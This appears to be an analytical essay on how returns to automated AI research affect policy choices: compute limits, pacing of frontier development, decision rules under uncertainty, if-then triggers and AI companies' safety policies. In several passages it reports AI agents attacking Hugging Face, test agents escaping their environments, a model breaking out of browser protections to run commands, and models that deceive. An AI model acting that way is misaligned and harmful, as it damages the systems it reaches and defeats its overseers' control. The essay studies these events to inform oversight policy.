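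For researchers who can start now, low returns have two effects that partly cancel out. Even if AI research were automated in 2027, low returns would give governments and other researchers years to help, so early work would be less neglected. But a slow takeoff would make a dictatorship less likely in the 2027 case, which would reduce the 29% or 54% advantage that early work has to make up for.

The probabilities of the arrival dates matter more than the returns. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the researcher has to achieve about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 case to prefer planning for it. In Kwa's model, plausible differences in the returns to software research move the median arrival date by only a couple of years. Many choices also depend on the date but hardly at all on what happens afterward. Forethought notes that outreach to high school students and support for junior politicians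 take years to pay off, while plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if little time remains.

### When to limit compute

Governments can slow AI by restricting chip exports or limiting the size of data centres. Whether these restrictions still work after AI takes over AI research depends heavily on the returns. The next table extends the simplest model by comparing a fixed number of chips with a number that doubles every year. It shows how many months software efficiency takes to double ten times after automation.

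| *r* | Chips double every year | Number of chips frozen | Delay from the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 | 52 | 28 months |
| 1 | 36 | 120 | 7 years |
| 0.7 | 63 | 642 | 48 years |

A freeze gains more than two years even in the fastest case. But if automation also immediately makes research ten times as fast, the freeze gains less than a month when *r* is 1.5, because ten doublings take 5.2 months with it and 4.6 months without it. With the same jump, the freeze still gains about three years when *r* is 0.7.

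These figures assume that AIs doing research need chips only to run. If they also need chips for experiments, a freeze holds back research more, as in the earlier examples with a low elasticity of substitution. A government that knew experiments were essential could limit chips late and still expect a large effect, even if *r* was high.

Limits that start before automation work better in every case. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, if the number of chips stopped growing while people still did the research, software progress would gradually slow from threefold a year to about 1.3-fold, and effective compute would grow at that same rate instead of 11-fold a year. So a government that expects high returns should act before automated researchers arrive, while one that is confident of low returns can wait to see what they do.

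Recent evidence about compute can seem contradictory. In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that chip production, electricity grids and the bandwidth between chips might limit AI progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR later saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months.

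METR was not confident about this, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge for themselves. In any case, a company whose supply of chips keeps growing may not be short of compute, even if a freeze would soon cause a shortage. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, but that finding is about why progress sped up, and doesn't show that progress could continue without more chips either.

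### Whether and when to slow development

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend planning research for a fast takeoff, but they warn against assuming one when choosing a wider strategy, because that choice may change how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain, which would be hard to understand and therefore especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But such an AI might also struggle to improve its own design, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think people should generally push for a slow takeoff when they can.

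This was a practical question by 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories write that it is hard to predict exactly how much automation will accelerate progress, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

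The lab employees who signed the open letter don't ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people can support preparing for a slowdown while disagreeing about whether it is time for one. If the returns to cognitive investment are high, there might be no time to develop the tools for a slowdown after the acceleration begins. If the returns are low, governments could still need those tools, for instance if agents kept breaking into computers faster than companies could fix the cause. Preparing is therefore the best choice in both cases, provided that the tools do little harm.

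Some signatories have doubts about that condition. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new instruments won't become excessive, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one, which is also a reason that doesn't depend on the returns.

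In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI companies to slow down now. He wants them to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators working inside every company to confirm that it is. He also wants common limits among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, an international agreement.

Amodei worries most that AI is speeding up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. That worry depends directly on the reinvestment curve. If *r* is low, the acceleration could fade without any intervention, though perhaps only after a burst lasting several years. Noahpinion's *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement* adds that AI's progress is clearer in engineering than in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. If AI couldn't acquire that ability, its development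 would still depend on human judgment, which would limit the pace.

His other worry is much less sensitive to the returns. He fears that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Companies could build more capable agents just by buying more chips. If Anthropic's acceleration is typical, progress used to be roughly half as fast as it is now. A return to that pace would stretch his 6 to 12 months to 12 to 24, but the same safeguards would be needed.

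Amodei also argues that extra time is more useful than it used to be. He says models in 2023 were too weak to show the problems that matter, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This claim is about what safety research can achieve, and it could be right or wrong at any value of *r*.

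In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

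Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait in Anthropic's own rule absurdly short. He supposes that a self-improving AI might need only six more generations to reach the critical point. Six waits under Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law could add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the extra time that Amodei wants.

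The actual delay is shorter than the waiting period, because the company can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research twice as fast, 14 days of work with the old one equals seven with the new one, so the rule delays research by seven days. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the delay is nearly 13 days. A waiting period therefore slows AI most when each generation improves research most. It also limits companies to about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four to six with the longer wait. If low returns kept generations many months apart anyway, this limit would hardly matter.

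Häggström's deeper objection is that slowing down isn't enough. He compares AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car. The comparison assumes that the edge is close. High returns make that more likely, but people who believe human-level AI could be catastrophic by itself can accept the comparison without assuming high returns. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he thinks so. Neither a high nor a low value of *r* would supply that explanation.

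Competition is a more serious problem for a company acting alone. A delay of a given length puts it further behind its rivals when progress is faster. A laboratory that expects high returns has the strongest reason to want everyone to slow down, but also takes the greatest risk by slowing down first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-funded laboratories in several countries.

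Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. To protect the American lead while companies slow down, he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American regulation would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal.

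This reply is strongest if returns are low and Chinese companies depend on American advances. If returns are high, a Chinese company that had automated its own research could speed up without American advances. An international agreement would then be more valuable than an American law, but harder to keep, since each country could gain more by breaking it.

Both kinds of rule need someone to check compliance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's delay because they never saw its original training schedule. Safety work is also exempt from the 14-day rule, and the company decides what counts as safety work. Amodei points to the embedded evaluators in response, but thezvi says AI companies haven't given those evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised.

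Evaluators would be useful even to a government that doesn't want a slowdown. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, as saying outsiders struggle to know how fast AI is progressing because most of the research happens inside the companies. A government that expects high returns needs that information to slow AI before AI research is fully automated. One that expects low returns can wait for particular dangers to appear, but it still needs the information to find out if its expectation is wrong.

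The table sets out the five decisions, with preparing for a slowdown separated from carrying it out.

| Decision | Who decides | Best action if returns are high | Best action if returns are low | Effect of the returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to do safety research | Researchers and funders | Start now, on faults that only very advanced AI will show | Start now, on faults that industry is likely to neglect | Timing usually stays the same, but topics change |
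| How far to rely on AI for safety research | AI companies and donors | Prepare faster human checks before the arrival date | Leave more of the research to AI | Changes in scale |
| Whether to concentrate on early arrival dates | Researchers and donors | Researchers who can start now plan for early dates, and donors for the mid-2030s | Much the same, but with less difference between the dates | Changes in scale |
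| When to limit compute | Governments | Before the arrival date | After it, if limits still seem necessary | Flips |
| Whether to develop tools for slowing AI | Governments, with AI companies | Develop them now | Develop them now | Stays the same |
| When to slow AI | Governments, with AI companies | Before AI takes over AI research | When particular dangers appear | Flips |

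## How should a planner act while the returns are unknown?

The best time to limit compute depends on whether the returns to cognitive investment are high or low, but a government that weighs the evidence carefully can't be confident of either. It still has to choose, because putting off the decision has the same effect as choosing to wait.

Suppose the government can limit the supply of chips now, wait, or prepare by passing the laws and hiring the inspectors it would need to impose limits quickly later. The payoffs below are invented and measure how well each option turns out. An option's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff in the same case.

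| Action | High returns | Low returns | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chips now | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Prepare | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 3 |

### Four rules for choosing

To maximize expected value, the government multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Preparing has the highest total when the probability of high returns is between about 22% and 67%, which includes even odds. Below that range the government should wait, and above it the government should limit chips now.

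This rule needs a probability, and there may be no good one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules, but there is neither a useful record nor a precise model for AI risk. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor think some restrictions meant to reduce the risk could increase it.

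The objection to precise probabilities is right, but a planner doesn't need one to decide whether to prepare for high returns. Two advisers who put the chance of high returns at 30% and 60% should both recommend preparing. The objection is more serious when the estimates are 10% and 80%, because the advisers then recommend different actions and have no agreed way to resolve their disagreement.

A government can choose without using probabilities by minimizing its largest possible regret. Regret is how far an action's payoff falls short of the best payoff available in the same case. Under this rule, the government prepares, because preparing falls short by at most 3 points. The rule's main weakness is that it ignores evidence about which case is more likely. A government with good reason to think high returns are only 5% likely would still prepare, for an expected payoff of about 8, although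 waiting has an expected payoff of 9.5.

The result can also depend on an option the government rejects. Suppose someone proposes a ban on all AI development, with a payoff of 20 if returns are high and −10 if they are low. The ban's largest regret is 20, so the government rejects it. But the proposal raises the best available payoff under high returns from 10 to 20. The largest regret from preparing is now 13, and the largest regret from limiting chips is 10. The government therefore switches to limiting chips, even though the payoffs of its original options have not changed.

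Another approach is to look for a robust policy, which does acceptably well in every plausible case. If the government insists on at least 5 points whatever happens, only preparing qualifies. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, turned this idea into a method called robust decision making. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how a system works or how likely each outcome is. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in many possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again.

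This method requires someone to decide which futures are plausible and what payoff is good enough. If the government required at least 8 points, none of its options would pass. Analysts who considered only values of *r* below 1 would find that waiting was robust. A robust policy can also have a lower expected payoff than the best bet. A government that thinks high returns are 80% likely gives up 1.2 points of expected payoff by preparing instead of limiting chips. At 10%, it gives up 1.1 points by preparing instead of waiting.

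The last rule is to act in stages. The government takes the steps that are useful now, decides what evidence would justify going further, and chooses again when that evidence arrives. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends this approach, with governments avoiding heavy regulation for now but spending almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. It argues that a 5% chance of improving such an important transition easily justifies the cost of a measure, even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted.

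A measure that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working is worth buying if success is worth more than $20 billion. This is a good argument for a large budget, but it is less help in deciding how to spend the money, because nearly any measure is worth buying if the stakes are high enough.

Acting in stages fails if the evidence comes too late. Preparing scores 7 when returns are high if the government sees what is happening and imposes limits in time. If the government acts too late and preparing scores only 1, preparing averages 4.5 at even odds, and limiting chips now is better. Preparing is the best choice at even odds only if it scores more than 4 when returns are high.

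### How much time the evidence leaves

The simplest model of automated AI research can show when evidence would arrive too late. Suppose *r* is 1.5, the number of chips is fixed, and nobody can be sure that progress is accelerating until software efficiency has doubled twice. The government then needs 12 months to respond, and it wants the response in place before the fifth doubling is complete, when software will be 32 times as efficient as at the start.

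If the first doubling takes 12 months, the signal is clear after about 21 months. That leaves about 18 months before the fifth doubling ends, and the government finishes with six months to spare. If the first doubling takes three months, every later one is also four times as fast. The signal is then clear after a little over five months, fewer than five remain, and the government finishes more than seven months late. By the time it finishes, software would have passed its tenth doubling and be over a thousand times as efficient, unless it had reached a ceiling first.

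Even this assumes that people read the signal quickly. If the first doubling takes three months, the second also takes three months when *r* is 1, but about 2.4 months when *r* is 1.5. Telling these cases apart requires noticing a difference of less than three weeks in a quantity that researchers currently struggle to measure at all.

The next table tests the plan in more cases. It shows the number of months between the second doubling and the end of the fifth. In the bottom row, the speed of research jumps tenfold when AI takes over.

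| First doubling takes | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 | 36 | 90 |
| 6 months | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| 3 months | 4.6 | 9 | 23 |
| 1.2 months | 1.8 | 3.6 | 9 |

A 12-month response arrives in time in six of the twelve cases. With a tenfold jump, it is late at every value of *r*, including 0.7. The number of successes isn't a probability, because there is no basis for assuming that the twelve cases are equally likely.

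A four-month response would succeed in ten of the twelve cases. Better monitoring helps less than a faster response. With *r* at 1.5 and a first doubling of three months, recognising the acceleration one doubling earlier gains 2.4 months, while shortening the response from 12 months to four gains eight. The government can save most of that time by preparing early, for example by passing a law before it needs to use it.

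### Two programmes for acting early

Two well-known proposals for acting under this uncertainty come from people with very different expectations. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and could begin within a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they reply to the view that the only preparation needed now is building AI that shares human goals, since such AI could solve every other problem later.

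They accept this view for some problems. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will add little if AI soon does it far better. But other problems may arrive before AI can help. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then control the superintelligent AI that might otherwise have restored the balance of power.

Some opportunities also expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that governments were already setting norms for autonomous weapons and would probably make major agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly sixty years. Other work is slow however good the advice, because countries must negotiate treaties, officials must learn about AI, and political leaders serve terms of several years.

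MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting example is an agreement the United States and China could make now that whichever develops superintelligent AI first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If the value of resources grows with their square root, the guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share, so the bargain is possible only while nobody knows who will win. Even with an early agreement, the winner could break it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make promises like this credible.

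They defend early preparation as a kind of insurance, since we would lose little by doing much of it even if no intelligence explosion happens. That is plausible for training civil servants to use AI, but less so for another of their suggestions, starting the intelligence explosion sooner so that it is less abrupt. Finding better algorithms now would leave fewer to find when AI takes over the research, but it would also leave less time to prepare and bring forward any danger from human-level AI. Starting sooner has these drawbacks whether or not returns are high, and it helps mainly if they are, so this suggestion isn't robust.

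Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take time to adopt new technology. They recommend a strategy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. They describe three groups of measures that should help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building up research on AI risks and technical expertise in government, and setting up direct defences such as early warning systems. A fourth group, which includes releasing models openly, would help if they are right about AI but could make superintelligent AI harder to control.

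Kapoor and Narayanan give a historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more. The internet became safer mainly through better software and faster repairs rather than restrictions on computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early years were painful, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that AI puts badly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

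| Measure | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government | For | For |
| Use of AI by officials | For | For, at a moderate pace |
| International cooperation | For | For |
| Wide access to AI | For, except dangerous knowledge | For, cautiously including open models |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | For, ideally under an international agreement | Against, if they amount to a licence |
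| Training AI to refuse to help people seize power | For | Sceptical of relying on the model's judgement |

Narayanan and Kapoor have found still more common ground with the scenario *AI 2027*, which forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides call for independent audits, public reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen, but they agree that secrecy would make it more dangerous.

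The two groups disagree about the returns but want the same measures. This is good evidence that the case for the measures doesn't depend on the returns, though not that the measures work. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the American federal government had taken no concrete action on these shared proposals by May 2026. But Winter and Bullock note that California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes.

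The two programmes conflict mainly over restrictions. Both worry about concentrated power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that merging all advanced AI development into one project could make it easier for someone to seize control. But Kapoor and Narayanan think limits on who can have powerful AI will delay wider access by a few months at most, because open models are only that far behind the best ones.

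The value of a few months' delay depends on the returns. If software takes a year to double in efficiency, a three-month delay changes little. If the first doubling takes three months and *r* is 1.5, a four-month delay is almost as long as the period between a clear signal and the fifth doubling. Defenders could use that time to repair the systems that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. Delay is therefore most valuable in this faster case, which they consider the least likely.

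Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend open release for now, provided that governments are ready to change course. The weakness in their plan is that acting in stages works best with reversible steps, and a company can't recall a very capable model after people have downloaded it. A government can at least lift an unnecessary limit on chips, although Winter and Bullock warn that regulations tend to persist.

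Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about AI refusals for a more practical reason. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from an advertiser or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters and other defences outside the model. MacAskill and Moorhouse are thinking of someone who uses AI in place of the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. If high returns let a small group do this within months, other institutions might have no time to respond, and the AI's refusal could be one of the few remaining obstacles. If returns are low, courts and voters have longer to act.

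### Plans tied to triggers

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a certain step if a certain event occurs, such as stopping work on a model if it turns out to be able to design biological weapons. People can agree on the promise without agreeing on how likely the event is. Someone who is sure the event will never happen gives up very little by signing. Such commitments are useful when people disagree about the returns, provided that everyone can recognise the event and the people who made the promise keep it.

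It can be difficult to tell when an intelligence explosion has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a threshold in advance, such as AI having automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. On Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026 but at least collaborated on more than 90%. Whether Anthropic had passed the halfway point therefore depended on whether collaboration counted as automation.

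OpenAI has a more precise trigger in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

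On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was developing. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development, as the framework required. In an announcement on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In testing, the model had broken out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer.

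The trigger affected what OpenAI did. The company acted when it couldn't rule the capability out, instead of waiting for proof, and accepted a delay. But the trigger wasn't the only cause. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Astra had no part in that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the intrusion and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. It is therefore hard to say how much delay the trigger alone would have caused.

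OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough to satisfy its own rule. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model. Further safeguards may stop many of the remaining attempts, but no outside body had to agree that they were sufficient. Eleven days after the first warning, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The new version could be stricter, but a company that can rewrite a rule just after it takes effect is not firmly bound by it.

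The trigger also came too late to prevent some harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the weeks before the announcement. A threshold set at a very high level of ability does not prevent harm from weaker models that are badly contained.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy as requiring a temporary pause in training more powerful models if safety procedures couldn't keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Under the new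 policy, Anthropic publishes detailed safety goals and reports on the risks from its models.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had promised to pause even if no other company did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The employee also says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by any AI company worthless.

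Nobody found out whether the company would have kept the pledge. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The company sensibly published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. When a safeguard takes little effort, a developer can adopt it without waiting to learn whether a model has crossed the threshold.

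Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. Version 3.1 of the policy makes clear that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, and later in 2026 Anthropic adopted a waiting period and delayed a training run. OpenAI also slowed down, but it had a trigger in place. A binding trigger is supposed to make a company stop when it would prefer to continue, and neither case shows that happening.

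Outside supervision could make a promise harder to abandon. Version 3.2 allows Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But a trust within one company can't restrain its competitors, and competition is the main reason a company would regret promising to pause alone. A law that applied the same trigger to every developer would make the promise harder to abandon and restrain competitors too, at least within one country.

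A law would still need a trigger that fires early enough. In version 3.1, Anthropic explains that its threshold for AI research means a doubling in the rate of progress of AI capabilities overall, rather than a doubling of its researchers' productivity. In the simplest model with *r* at 1.5, the pace doubles only after software efficiency has doubled three times. If the first doubling took 12 months, fewer than 11 months would then remain before the fifth was complete, and a 12-month response would be late. (Anthropic measures against the pace from 2018 to 2024, so its own threshold could fire before AI does all the research. A large jump at automation would set it off at once.)

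A trigger based on the share of research that AI does would usually fire sooner, but it would also fire if returns were low and progress was about to fade. A false alarm matters less if the response imposes little burden. A government could therefore require more reporting when AI does half of the research, and limit compute only when there is evidence of acceleration or a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

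### What has to come before the evidence

Measurement has to come first, because a trigger is useless if only the company knows whether it has fired. Inspectors need a legal right to see internal data. They also need to record the pace of research before automation, because they can't reconstruct that baseline later.

Legal powers and trained staff also have to be in place beforehand. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and design flexible powers. A government that started from nothing when the signal became clear, and needed three years, would finish comfortably before the fifth doubling in only two of the twelve cases in the timing table. In both cases, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes at least six months.

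Detailed rules can usually wait. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. A government that wrote precise limits for today's training methods could easily make the same mistake. A safer law would establish who may impose limits, on what evidence and for how long, and leave the technical details for later. If returns turned out to be low, the same officials could deal with dangerous human-level AI, so the money spent on them wouldn't all be wasted.

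International agreements also need to come early, since each country has more reason to bargain while it might still lose. Governments could sign an agreement that takes effect only when inspectors in each country confirm that the trigger has been met. That would answer the objection to pausing alone, but it would require countries to let foreign inspectors see some of their most valuable secrets.

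These preparations might make a four-month response possible. But if automation makes research ten times as fast and *r* is 1 or more, fewer than four months remain after the signal. A government that expects such a jump would have to put limits into force before automation, without waiting for evidence of acceleration.
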